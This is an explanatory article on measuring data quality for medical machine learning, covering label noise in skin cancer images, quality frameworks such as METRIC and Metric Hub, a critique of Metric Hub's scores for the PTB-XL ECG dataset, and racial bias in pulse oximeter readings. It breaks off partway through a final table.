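# Data quality in medical machine learning: measuring accuracy, label noise, completeness and currency

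## What data quality means for medical machine learning

Medical machine learning uses clinical data to train programs that make predictions about patients, such as whether a mole is cancerous or how likely someone is to have a stroke. An algorithm derives the program's rules from many past cases, and developers then check the finished program, called a model, on other past cases. These cases come from hospitals, clinics and laboratories, where instruments drift out of calibration, doctors disagree, staff leave fields empty and diagnoses go out of date.

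Data quality is how well data suit a particular use. Researchers usually break it into dimensions, which are characteristics for judging a dataset, such as completeness. A data quality metric is a formula or procedure that assigns a value to a dimension.

### Training data, test data and the reference standard

An experiment on skin cancer contains all the parts of such a system. In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of model for image analysis, using 804 magnified images of skin lesions. Half showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and half showed nevi, or ordinary moles. The features, the inputs from which a model predicts, were the pixels of each image. The label, the answer the model should give, was "melanoma" or "nevus". Training data are the cases from which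 the model learns. Test data are cases held back from training, and their labels serve as the answer key.

Every image in this experiment had two labels. One was the majority vote of about 21 dermatologists, who saw only the image. The other came from a biopsy, the examination of tissue under a microscope. The biopsy was the reference standard, the best available determination of the truth. It can be wrong, but less often than a judgment by eye. Against the biopsy, the dermatologists' vote was wrong for 141 of the 402 melanomas and 136 of the 402 nevi, about 34% of all images. Dermatologists do better in ordinary practice, because this study included only lesions that had been biopsied, which were largely borderline cases.

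Hekler and colleagues then trained and tested the network with every combination of the two labels. The table gives the share of test images on which the network matched the answer key.

| Labels in the training data | Dermatologists' vote as answer key | Biopsy as answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' vote | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

The right-hand column shows the harm from errors in training data. Training the same type of network on the same images, but with dermatologists' labels instead of biopsy labels, cut its accuracy against the biopsy from 73.8% to 64.2% and the share of melanomas it found from 76% to 70%. A model trained on the dermatologists' labels would be less accurate in every clinic that used it.

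Errors in test data instead distort a model's measured performance but not the model itself, as the bottom row shows. The biopsy-trained network is equally good at recognising melanoma in both cells, but its score drops to 64.5% when it is tested against the dermatologists' vote. With test labels like these, developers can't tell how good a model is, and they might discard a good one or release a bad one.

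When training and test labels contain the same errors, testing may not reveal them. The network with the highest score in the table, 75.0%, agreed with the biopsy only 64.2% of the time. A developer who had only the dermatologists' labels would see the 75.0% score and no sign of a problem.

Good diagnosis can't explain why the network agreed with the dermatologists on 75% of the test images. A diagnostician who matched the biopsy every time would agree with them on only 250 of the 384 images, or 65.1%. The network must have picked up visual features that mislead dermatologists, and Hekler and colleagues likewise suspect that it learned a systematic error the dermatologists make. The study tested only one network design on a small set of images, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

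Models can sometimes tolerate a moderate share of wrong training labels. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images* describes tissue-image models that tolerated deliberate mislabelling of up to about 10% of training cases in a task with two possible labels, and up to about 20% for lung and colon cancer. But tolerance of one kind of error is a poor guide to tolerance of another, because random mistakes are less likely to affect a model than mistakes that recur on similar images.

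### Fitness for use

The dermatologists' labels are bad data for a model that should detect cancer, but exactly right for a model that should predict what a panel of dermatologists would say. This dependence on purpose is called fitness for use, a phrase that Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, took from research on the quality of manufactured products. They asked people who worked with data what quality meant to them, collected 179 attributes, had 355 business school alumni rate 118 attributes for importance, and reduced the ratings to 15 dimensions in four categories. They put accuracy in the "intrinsic" category, for qualities that data have in their own right, and completeness and timeliness in the "contextual" category, for qualities that someone can judge only with a task in mind. They had at first grouped completeness with accuracy, but moved it because 12 of the 18 people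 who sorted the dimensions put it with relevance to the task.

Researchers who wanted to reuse hospital records built their own schemes on this idea. Weiskopf and Weng (2018), in *Methods for quality assessment in secondary use of EHR data*, summarise their 2013 review of 95 articles on electronic health records (EHRs), which identified five dimensions of data quality. Completeness is whether a truth about the patient is present in the record, and correctness is whether what is present is true. Concordance is agreement between entries or between sources, plausibility is whether an entry makes sense in light of other knowledge, and currency is whether it represents the patient at the time of interest. Weiskopf and Weng regard concordance and plausibility as proxies for correctness, which often cannot be checked directly. Of the 95 articles, 61 assessed completeness and only 4 assessed currency.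 Kahn, Callahan and colleagues (2016), in *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework*, later merged the competing vocabularies into three categories: conformance (whether data follow the prescribed format), completeness and plausibility. They also separated verification, a check against an organisation's own data, from validation, a check against an accepted gold standard. When projects use a scheme, it is still usually one of these two. Lighterness, Adcock and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality–Driven Improvement in Health Care*, reviewed 39 projects to improve clinical data and found that six used a framework, of which three used Weiskopf and Weng's and three used Kahn's.

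### The METRIC framework

The health-record schemes only partly fit machine learning. They tend to examine individual patients' records and often leave out whether the dataset as a whole resembles the population a model will serve. Machine learning researchers mostly studied one or two dimensions of data quality at a time, typically by deliberately damaging a dataset and measuring the fall in a model's performance. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) aimed to join the two literatures in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*. They screened 5,408 studies and kept 120, from which they extracted 461 terms for aspects of data quality, many with conflicting definitions or none. They grouped the terms by meaning into 15 dimensions, some with subdimensions, and sorted the dimensions into five clusters.

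The measurement process cluster covers problems that arise while people and devices produce the data, and the timeliness cluster covers the effects of time passing afterwards. The table gives slightly simplified definitions from both clusters, with examples from Schwabe and colleagues.

| Dimension | Subdimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device error | Accuracy | How close values are to the real ones | A patient's movement distorts an EEG, a recording of brain activity |
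| Device error | Precision | How widely the errors spread around zero | Two haemoglobin readings from one blood sample differ |
| Human-induced error | Noisy labels | How accurate and precise the labels from human labellers are | Two radiologists outline the same structure differently, through differing opinions or shaky hands |
| Human-induced error | Carelessness | How far negligence or slips cause faulty data | Staff habitually round blood pressure, from 121/82 to 120/80 |
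| Human-induced error | Outliers | How far values depart from the expected distribution | A patient's age is above 150 |
| Completeness | (none) | How far values are present | An entry is missing |
| Source credibility | Expertise | How much knowledge and experience went into measuring and processing | A second-semester student, and not a trained physician, made the diagnosis |
| Source credibility | Traceability | How far the history of the data is available | Nobody documented how columns were rescaled, or the raw data are out of reach |
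| Source credibility | Data poisoning | How far someone falsified values on purpose | Someone selects patients in a way that inflates performance |
| Timeliness | Age | Whether the age of the values suits the task | Cholesterol readings from 20 years ago serve to predict patients' current heart risk |
| Timeliness | Currency | How far values are up to date | New medical knowledge leads to a different diagnosis, so the label changes |

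Traceability is close to what many authors call provenance, the documented origin of data and the changes that people have made to them since.

The other three clusters concern the dataset as a whole. Representativeness is whether the data cover the intended patients in sufficient numbers and detail. A dataset without anyone under 30 is unrepresentative if the model is for all ages. Informativeness is how much the data convey. It includes informative missingness, a pattern of gaps that carries information about the patient. For example, an empty cholesterol field may mean that the doctor saw no reason to test, which suggests a low risk of heart disease. Consistency covers formats, contradictions and the stability of distributions. A record of a five-year-old who is 180 cm tall is inconsistent.

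Schwabe and colleagues left privacy, security and documentation out of the framework because they consider these preconditions for using a dataset, whereas the framework covers the content from which a model learns. The framework also assumes that the dataset has a known purpose, so it can't be used to judge a dataset in isolation.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

**Systematic error and random scatter.** Suppose that a patient's true haemoglobin is 120 grams per litre. An analyser that returns 125 every time has a systematic error, or bias, of 5 and no scatter at all. An analyser that returns 114, 120 and 126 has scatter and, on those three readings, no bias. In symbols, a reading is

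x = t + b + e

where t is the true value, b is the bias and e is a random error that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The mean squared error is then b² + σ². Averaging n independent readings shrinks the second term to σ²/n and leaves b² untouched. It follows that repeated measurements expose scatter even when nobody knows the true value, while bias shows up only against a reference standard. Schwabe and colleagues note that for medical data a true value is usually unattainable. Their 2024 definitions reserve "accuracy" for bias and call scatter "precision". The 2026 revision of the framework, by Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hub*, folds both into one dimension called accuracy.

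**Label accuracy and agreement between labellers.** Label accuracy is how often labels match a reference standard, and agreement is how often labellers match each other. The METRIC definition of noisy labels covers both, though its example, two radiologists drawing different outlines, shows only disagreement. Disagreement proves that errors exist. If two doctors choose between two diagnoses and differ on 10% of cases, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates must average at least 5%. They may also both be wrong on any number of the remaining 90%, so agreement proves little about accuracy. In the skin cancer experiment, the majority vote of about 21 dermatologists per image was wrong for a third of the images. A single doctor's judgments also vary over time. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls this intraobserver variability, as distinct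 from interobserver variability between experts, and identifies fatigue and cognitive bias as common causes.

When a reference standard exists, a transition matrix can summarise the errors. Its entry τᵢⱼ is the probability that a case with true label i carries the label j. The matrix for the dermatologists' vote in Hekler and colleagues' data is as follows.

| True diagnosis (biopsy) | Label "melanoma" | Label "nevus" |
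|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Nevus | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The network's 75% agreement with the dermatologists shows that which melanomas received the wrong label was far from random. The matrix leaves out this information, and it looks almost symmetric, as if a third of the labels had been flipped at random.

**Age and currency.** The age of data is the time between recording a value and using it. Currency is the extent to which the value is still valid when it is used. A blood group recorded 20 years ago is still current for nearly everyone, while a heart rate from this morning may already be useless. Labels can lose currency even if nothing about the patient has changed, because a medical definition is revised or hospitals switch to a new coding system. Age is simple to compute from two dates and is mainly useful as a warning to check currency. The terms are used inconsistently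 in the literature, where "timeliness" may mean age, currency, or the delay before staff enter an event into the record. Schwabe and colleagues point out that labels in the latest coding system don't help if the clinics that will use the model have not adopted it.

**Completeness as present values and completeness as coverage.** In machine learning, completeness usually means the share of values that are there:

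completeness = 1 − (missing values ÷ total values)

Wang and Strong used completeness in a wider sense, to mean the breadth, depth and scope of the information. A table with no empty cells scores 100% on the formula even if it contains no patients under 30. In *Measuring the Quality of Datasets*, Harkener, Bott and colleagues (2026) treat case completeness and data completeness as separate requirements in health research. Case completeness is harder to measure because patients missing from the dataset leave no empty cells to count. Estimating it requires outside information, such as a second register of the same disease.

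Even when completeness concerns only the values inside a record, the share of complete records depends heavily on the definition. Weiskopf and Weng tested several definitions on a New York hospital database with 3.9 million patients. They found that 18.5% of patients had a complete record if it needed one visit with a written note. The figure was 11.8% if it needed at least 15 laboratory results or medication orders, adjusted for their spacing over time, and 11.4% if it needed a date of birth, a sex, a diagnosis, a laboratory test and a medication order. Only 0.6% of records met these three definitions and a fourth, which was based on how well a record can be used to predict gaps in the patient's care.

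The two senses of completeness can also conflict. Weiskopf and Weng studied 5,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. As they raised the number of data points a record needed to count as complete, the mix of patients shifted towards sicker people, who have more tests and prescriptions. A researcher who keeps only the fullest records therefore gets fewer gaps but a less representative population.

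### Why a model's score does not measure its data

Becker and colleagues object to the common practice of judging data only by how well a model performs. Performance also depends on the model's design, its settings and how its developers trained it, so a poor score may come from a poor model on sound data. A high score may come from test data that don't resemble the clinic, or from an artefact in the data that correlates with the diagnosis. Adding rare diseases and a wider range of patients improves the data but makes the test harder, so the average score can fall even though the model may be getting more useful.

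According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, deep networks trained on noisy labels tend to learn real signals first and then begin to memorise the wrong labels too, which produces high internal performance that doesn't carry over to patients. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, therefore recommend answering four questions separately, since a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next: whether individual records are sound, whether the dataset covers the population, whether the model has learned what the data contain, and whether it helps in clinical work.

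Model scores can still provide useful evidence about data. Hekler and colleagues could use them this way because they kept the images and the type of network constant, changed only the labels, and had a biopsy for every test image. An ordinary project has one set of labels and one score, and nothing to compare them with.

Cleaning measured inputs as thoroughly as possible is often a mistake. Schwabe and colleagues explain that a model trained on nearly noise-free recordings has not learned to detect a signal in a noisy one, so it may fail in a clinic where electrodes slip and patients move. The level and structure of the noise in training data should resemble what the model will meet in use, and deliberately adding noise to the training data sometimes improves performance. This reasoning does not extend to wrong labels in test data, where each error makes the reference answers less trustworthy.

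### Three steps from a dimension to a judgment

A developer can use a list of dimensions to decide what to check in the data. Schwabe and colleagues describe three steps for assessing each dimension: choosing a metric, computing it, and deciding whether the result is adequate for the intended use.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 patient records, 6,000 contain a cholesterol reading. The metric for completeness is the share of records with a reading, and the computation gives 60%. The third step, judging whether 60% is enough, depends on how the model will be used. If it will interpret results for patients whose doctors have ordered a cholesterol test, every patient it is used for will have a reading, and the 4,000 gaps may hardly matter. If it will estimate heart risk for the general population, the gaps are a serious problem, because the 6,000 patients with readings are probably those whose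 doctors already suspected something.

The first two steps are further along than the third. Schwabe and colleagues estimate that about half of the 15 dimensions can be measured mostly with numbers, and Becker and colleagues have since assembled a library of 60 metrics. The third step has no established thresholds. Becker and colleagues doubt that any fixed threshold suits all purposes, even though the EU's AI Act already requires the data behind high-risk systems to be as error-free and complete as possible for their purpose. To find a threshold for one particular use, researchers would have to worsen a single dimension gradually until the model begins to fail. This is difficult because changing one dimension tends to affect others. For example, when Weiskopf and Weng applied a stricter rule for complete records, the remaining patients were sicker.

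## Scoring an ECG dataset on every dimension: PTB-XL

The 2024 METRIC framework lists what to check in a medical dataset but gives no formulas. In January 2026, Becker and colleagues supplied formulas in Metric Hub, a library of 60 metrics. They tried it on PTB-XL, a public collection of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. PTB-XL has no reference standard for its measurements. Several of the resulting numbers don't mean what they appear to mean, and two are probably wrong.

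### The library and its decision trees

Twenty researchers from TEF-Health, an EU project, collected the metrics in four rounds. They worked in five subgroups, one for each cluster of the framework, and then swapped clusters to check and extend each other's lists. Becker and colleagues relied on expert opinion because the field has few established methods, and they don't regard the library of metrics as complete.

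The revised framework has 26 dimensions on a single level, with no subdimensions. It merges precision into accuracy and drops outliers as a separate dimension because they affect several others. It also combines variety in demographics with variety in data sources, renames expertise "source credibility", and adds task relevance. Fourteen of the 26 dimensions are suited mainly to quantitative measurement, and the library covers only these.

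Each metric has a card with its formula, its range of values, the data it suits and its known pitfalls. Five pitfalls recur across the library: dependence on a parameter the user must choose, and sensitivity to outliers, missing values, small samples and unbalanced data.

Many of the 60 metrics need information that a given dataset lacks, so nobody should compute them all. Becker and colleagues therefore drew a decision tree for each of the 14 dimensions. A developer answers questions about the data, such as how many people labelled each case, and the tree leads to one or more suitable metrics. Recording the answers also lets an auditor retrace the choice. The trees appear in the paper, but Fraunhofer's *Data Quality Makes or Breaks Your Model*, which introduces the Metric Hub website, lists them as "coming soon" on the site.

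### Following the tree for accuracy

*PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes 21,837 ten-second recordings from 18,885 patients. Each recording has 12 leads, which record the heart from different angles. Clinics made the recordings between 1989 and 1996. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, which also runs the Metric Hub website, later acquired and published them. Every recording is labelled with statements from a standard list of 71, such as "normal ECG" or a type of heart attack. Becker and colleagues assumed a model that predicts the diagnosis from the signal.

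The first question in the tree for accuracy is whether a ground truth exists. This can be a gold-standard measurement or repeated measurements, although repeats reveal only scatter, not bias. With repeats, a developer could compute the Bland-Altman coefficient of repeatability, which is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences between paired readings. PTB-XL has no gold-standard measurement for any recording. It has several ECGs for 2,127 patients, but these were recorded on different occasions, and the heart may have changed in between.

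The next question in the tree is whether anyone measured a blank sample, one known to contain none of the substance of interest. For example, a laboratory that tests blood for PSA, a marker of prostate cancer, can measure serum without PSA several times and use the background signal to work out the smallest amount its method can detect. PTB-XL has no equivalent measurement, which leaves entropy as the only metric. Becker and colleagues expect most medical datasets to reach the same point in the tree.

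### Entropy as a proxy for noise

Entropy measures unpredictability. The card in Metric Hub gives Shannon's formula,

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of a particular error x. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical haemoglobin analysers, with errors in grams per litre. Where there are three possible errors, they are equally likely.

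| Errors | Entropy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always +5 | 0 bits | 25 |
| −6, 0 or +6 | 1.58 bits | 24 |
| −1, 0 or +1 | 1.58 bits | 0.67 |

The analyser with the largest mean squared error has the best possible entropy, because it is wrong by the same amount every time. The other two have equal entropy, although one makes errors six times as large. Entropy does not measure bias or error size, and the card includes a warning about error size.

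The formula also needs a list of errors, and compiling one requires knowing the true values. For PTB-XL, Becker and colleagues therefore used sample entropy instead, which needs only the signal. Sample entropy is −ln(A/B), where B is the number of pairs of short stretches in the signal that match within a chosen tolerance, and A is the number of those pairs that still match when each stretch is extended by one value.

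Two short series show how it works:

- 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2
- 1 2 2 1 2 1 1 2

Both series contain four 1s and four 2s, so their values have the same Shannon entropy. If we compare stretches of one value and require an exact match, each series has nine pairs of equal values whose next values can also be compared. The first series is perfectly predictable, so the next values match in all nine pairs, which gives −ln(9/9) = 0. The second is not perfectly predictable, and the next values match in only four pairs, which gives −ln(4/9) = 0.81.

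The mean sample entropy of PTB-XL was 0.10. In a recording with that value, about 90% of the pairs of stretches that match still match when each is extended by one sample. Becker and colleagues conclude that the measurements may be relatively clean.

Even the cautious conclusion is weak, because both the instrument and the heart affect sample entropy. PTB-XL includes 1,514 recordings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can raise the score of a flawless recording by making it less predictable. But a dead electrode that produces a flat line would score close to 0, and a constant voltage offset wouldn't change the score. PTB also resampled the signals from the devices' 400 samples per second to 500, which tends to smooth a signal and so make it more predictable.

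PTB-XL includes annotations that can be used to test sample entropy as a proxy for noise. A technical expert checked the whole dataset and marked steady noise in 14.94% of recordings, bursts of noise in 2.81%, and electrode problems in 0.14%. The expert also marked baseline drift, and 77.01% of recordings have no marks. If sample entropy measures noise, marked recordings should have higher values than unmarked ones with the same diagnosis. A single mean for the whole dataset can't show this difference, and it can also hide a noisy minority of recordings.

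### The scores and their meaning

The 16 selected metrics gave values for 10 of the 14 dimensions. Noisy labels received no value, and the results include no metric for informative missingness, distribution drift or syntactic consistency (whether entries use permitted values).

Becker and colleagues also computed the metrics for three subsets they had deliberately distorted. One contained 4,000 men and 1,000 women. Another contained only recordings from one device type, the CS-12. The third contained 250 recordings from healthy patients and 4,750 others. The table gives the main results.

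| Metric | Full dataset | Mostly men | One device | Few healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of measurements | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Completeness of metadata | 37% | 37% | 37% | 36% |
| Noisy labels | no value | no value | no value | no value |
| Mean sample entropy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Currency | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Class imbalance ratio | 3.59 | 3.24 | 4.41 | 8.77 |
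| Balance of sexes (Hill number) | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Variety of devices (Hill number) | 5.59 | 5.13 | 1.00 | 5.04 |
| Age range (years) | 298 | 295 | 278 | 290 |
| Mean age (years) | 62.77 | 60.84 | 70.88 | 69.71 |
| Correlation of age with diagnosis | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Difference between men and women | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Completeness.** The 100% for measurements means that no signal value is missing. The values can still be wrong, since a flat line from a dead electrode counts as present.

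The metadata are the details stored with each recording, such as age, weight, device and remarks on noise. Their reported completeness of 37% is probably a mistake, and looks like the share of missing values. Wagner and colleagues report that 32% of recordings have an entry for height, 43% for weight and 61% for the heart's electrical axis, with similar rates for the other sparse columns. More than half of the 26 columns, including sex, device and date, appear to be full or nearly full. Together these rates imply that about 63% of the cells contain a value and 37% are empty. The Metric Hub paper defines completeness inconsistently, as one minus the missing share in its card but as the ratio of missing values to total values in its description of the decision tree. Becker and colleagues point out that even 37% completeness needn't indicate poor quality, because the columns cover such varied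 details.

A completeness figure of 63% would still be misleading, because many of the empty cells are not missing data. In the columns for noise, drift and electrode problems, an empty cell means that the expert noted nothing wrong. The two columns for the stage of a heart attack apply only to patients who had one. Leaving out these columns, and those for extra beats and pacemakers, brings completeness close to 90%. Height and weight values are actually missing, and staff recorded both more often in the early years of the collection. These gaps don't affect a model that reads only the signal, but a model that needs weight would lack it for 57% of recordings.

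**Noisy labels.** Measuring agreement between labellers requires at least two labels per case, but most PTB-XL recordings have only one set. A second cardiologist checked many of them, but by reviewing the first reading rather than labelling independently. Nobody kept a precise record of which recordings were checked this way or which diagnoses changed. For 26.3% of the recordings, Wagner and colleagues can't confirm that any doctor checked the ECG machine's automatic interpretation, though they think the share that went unchecked is much smaller. They divided the dataset into ten parts and kept these recordings out of the two meant for validation and testing, so the labels in those two parts are more reliable than the training labels.

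The dataset also contained duplicate recordings, which provide a small accidental test of its labels, but the metric for duplicates found none among the 21,837 recordings. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022) report on the download page for the current version, *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, that they removed 38 duplicates, leaving 21,799 recordings. The metric may have missed them because it compared whole records, including identification numbers, which differ even when the signals are the same.

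The original labelling had treated the copies as separate recordings. The change log in PhysioNet's *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset 1.0.3* covers the first 36 removals and lists changes to the signal's diagnostic statements for 16 of them. In one case the label changed from a heart attack to "non-specific" changes, and in two cases it changed from abnormal to normal. The sample is too small and too far from random to estimate an error rate for the dataset, but it shows that the same signal could receive different labels, which the blank in the results does not reflect. In seven of the 36 pairs, one copy was in the training data and the other in the validation or test data, so developers could have evaluated a model on a signal it was trained on.

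The currency score of 0.36 looks low on a scale from 0 to 1, but it depends on an assumed rate at which the recordings lose value, which Becker and colleagues set at 10⁻⁹. Halving that rate would raise the score to about 0.60 without any change to the data. Because the score is based on this rate and the recordings' age, it doesn't show whether ECGs from the early 1990s still resemble those that a model would read today.

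**Age.** The recorded ages span 298 years because the dataset's creators replaced the ages of the oldest patients with 300 to protect their privacy. Becker and colleagues state that this applied to patients over 99, but Wagner and colleagues and PhysioNet both put the limit at 90 and over. The implausible range exposes a code that a model would otherwise treat as a real age.

The same code distorts other metrics less visibly. The standard deviation of age is 32.31 years, roughly twice the value estimated from the middle half of the ages. An age of 300 in little more than 1% of records is enough to explain the difference. Each additional percentage point of such records adds about 2.4 years to the mean. The code also distorts the reported correlation between age and diagnosis, since this type of correlation is sensitive to outliers.

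**Level of detail.** Metric Hub uses sampling frequency as a measure of detail, and the result for PTB-XL was 500 samples per second. That is correct for the files, but the devices recorded only 400 samples per second, and resampling can't add detail. Finding the lower figure requires provenance information, in this case the description of the processing in Wagner and colleagues' paper.

### What the distorted subsets test

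Each distortion clearly changed the metrics meant to detect it. A Hill number is the effective number of categories, and the reported values fit the version 1/Σp², where p is the share of each category. With 80% men and 20% women it is 1/(0.64 + 0.04) = 1.47, while an even split would give 2. For the subset with one device it is 1. The class imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, rose from 3.59 to 8.77 when Becker and colleagues removed most of the healthy patients.

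The completeness and currency metrics barely changed, and Becker and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as confirming that their approach detects meaningful changes. The pattern does confirm this for variety and class balance, but it provides almost no evidence for the measurement process and timeliness, because nobody deleted values, changed labels or made the recordings older. A metric that never responds to anything would also have stayed constant. A direct test would be to degrade each of these properties by a known amount and check whether its metric changes accordingly.

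Entropy rose from 0.10 to 0.13 in the subset with one device. But Becker and colleagues had chosen that device, the CS-12, because its recordings had the highest mean entropy among the devices with more than 1,000 recordings, so a rise was certain. They also warn against attributing the rise to the device, because the mix of diagnoses and the patients' ages changed too, and either could have made the signals less predictable. Some of the apparent change in age may come from the code 300.

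Some metrics also changed in subsets that were not designed to affect them. In the subset with few healthy patients, the measured difference between men's and women's data rose to 0.33, and the correlation between age and diagnosis fell by half. In the subset with a distorted balance of sexes, the difference between men's and women's data rose only to 0.22. A developer who saw only these numbers could easily misidentify the cause.

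### Thresholds and overall scores

There are no thresholds yet to separate good scores from bad, so Becker and colleagues suggest using the scores to compare subsets of the same dataset and to identify values near the end of their possible range, which may deserve a closer look. Comparing different datasets is less reliable because most of the metrics depend on properties particular to each dataset. Becker and colleagues hope research will at least produce rough ranges for typical uses.

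They would also like to combine the metrics into a score for each dimension, each cluster or a whole dataset, which would be easier to explain to users. They propose three forms:

- a weighted average, with weights that depend on the use
- a traffic light, with a minimum threshold for each metric
- a grade like the Nutri-Score, the label from A to E on packaged food in several European countries

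*MetricLib* (Seyferth, Becker and colleagues, 2026) presents the toolkit that produced the PTB-XL results. The toolkit now offers aggregated scores to help users find weak points quickly.

A single average of the PTB-XL results would be misleading. Measurement completeness (1.00) and currency (0.36) average 0.68, but the average falls to 0.37 if the reported metadata completeness is used instead of measurement completeness, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them. An average also lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on an unrelated one, even though a full set of signal values doesn't correct a wrong diagnosis. The missing score for noisy labels is a bigger problem, because leaving it out assumes that label noise is not a problem, while counting it as zero assumes that the labels are worthless.

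Some metrics don't combine well even in principle. Becker and colleagues checked entropy against a published list of requirements for data quality metrics and found that it only partly meets the requirements for sound aggregation and well-founded parameters. They kept it because there are few alternatives for a dataset without a reference standard. That is a fair reason to report entropy separately with a warning, but not to add it to a total, where the warning would be lost. The total would also miss any errors that its component metrics all miss. Tian and colleagues note that automated metrics find only known patterns of error and miss bias and errors of meaning, such as a correctly formatted but wrong diagnosis.

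The traffic light stops strengths from offsetting weaknesses if one red light is enough to reject a dataset, but it needs the missing thresholds. Epic, a supplier of electronic health record software, applies a similar rule in Cosmos, a database that pools patient data from many healthcare organisations. According to *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation*, Cosmos has a threshold for each metric, based on how complete the data likely need to be for accurate conclusions, the judgment of clinicians and data scientists, and published figures. An organisation's data become available only when they meet every threshold that applies to it, so an outpatient clinic doesn't have to meet the thresholds for hospital stays. Epic repeats the checks each quarter. Because Cosmos serves many different studies, data that pass may still be unfit for a particular model.

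## Accuracy of measured values: pulse oximeters

PTB-XL has no reference standard for its signals, so its accuracy score had to be based on entropy. Hospitals can check measurements of oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen, much more directly. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, estimates it through the skin within seconds. Staff get the reference value by drawing blood from an artery and analysing it in a blood gas machine. Many patients in intensive care have both measurements within minutes of each other, so researchers can subtract one from the other and study the errors.

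### How skin pigment affects the reading

The clip shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less of the red and more of the infrared than haemoglobin without it. To isolate arterial blood from everything else in the finger, the device uses the pulse, since each heartbeat pushes in a little more blood and briefly raises the absorption. The software computes a ratio,

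R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

and a calibration curve converts R into a percentage. Manufacturers fit the curve to people whose arterial saturation they know.

Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light and can make the reading less accurate. In an ideal device it would cancel out of R, because a steady absorber dims the pulsing and steady parts by the same factor. One reason it doesn't in real devices is that their red lights emit a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones, which changes the R that corresponds to a given saturation. A curve fitted mostly to light-skinned people then gives the wrong percentage for dark skin. In *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, Tobin and Jubran (2022) recall that as early as 1990 they attributed such errors to calibration data drawn largely from White subjects. The algorithms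 are trade secrets, and they knew of no manufacturer that had tried to adjust them since.

### Measuring the error

The table shows invented readings from two devices on the same six patients. Each error is the reading minus the arterial value, in percentage points.

| Arterial value | Device A | Error of A | Device B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 85 | +1 | 86 | +2 |
| 86 | 89 | +3 | 83 | −3 |
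| 88 | 90 | +2 | 87 | −1 |
| 90 | 92 | +2 | 91 | +1 |
| 92 | 93 | +1 | 95 | +3 |
| 94 | 97 | +3 | 92 | −2 |

With d for an error, d̄ for the mean error and n for the number of pairs, the usual metrics are as follows.

| Metric | Formula | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error (bias) | d̄ = Σd ÷ n | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard deviation of the errors (s) | √(Σ(d − d̄)² ÷ (n − 1)) | 0.9 | 2.4 |
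| Bland-Altman limits of agreement | d̄ ± 1.96s | +0.2 to +3.8 | −4.6 to +4.6 |
| Root-mean-square error | √(Σd² ÷ n) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Correlation with the arterial value | Pearson's r | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The limits of agreement should contain about 95% of errors if the errors are normally distributed, although six pairs are far too few to estimate the limits well. Manufacturers report the root-mean-square error in device testing, under the name A_RMS. It is the same for both devices because the squared errors in each column add up to 28. Its square is the mean squared error, b² + σ², which is 4 + 0.67 for device A and 0 + 4.67 for device B (dividing by n rather than n − 1 in the variance). A_RMS alone therefore doesn't show how much of the error is systematic.

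Device A's uncorrected readings make every patient look healthier than they are, but subtracting 2 from each reading would nearly correct the error. Device B needs repeated readings to average out its scatter.

Correlation is misleading here because it is higher for the biased device. It measures only how closely the readings fit a straight-line relationship with the arterial values, so adding another 3 points to every reading from device A would leave the coefficient at 0.98.

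### Hidden low oxygen by patient group

In their 1990 study of ventilated patients, Tobin and Jubran found that the mean and the standard deviation of oximeter errors were each around 2 points in White patients and above 3 in Black patients. The subject drew wide attention only during the covid-19 pandemic, after Sjoding and colleagues (2020) published an analysis of American hospital records. They counted cases of occult hypoxaemia, in which the oximeter reading looks reassuring but the arterial value is dangerously low. Their data came from patients receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital and from intensive care patients at 178 hospitals. The oximeter and arterial measurements in each pair were taken at most 10 minutes apart.

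When pulse oximeters in Michigan read 92% to 96%, arterial oxygen saturation was below 88% in 88 of 749 paired measurements from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6%). Adjusting for age, sex and cardiovascular failure barely changed these rates.

Others have since repeated the comparison. In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) used the first pair of readings from each of 87,971 hospital encounters in five databases. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) includes an analysis of OpenOximetry data by skin tone instead of race.

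| Data | Oximeter reading | Arterial value | White patients or light skin | Black patients or dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sjoding and colleagues, Michigan | 92–96% | below 88% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
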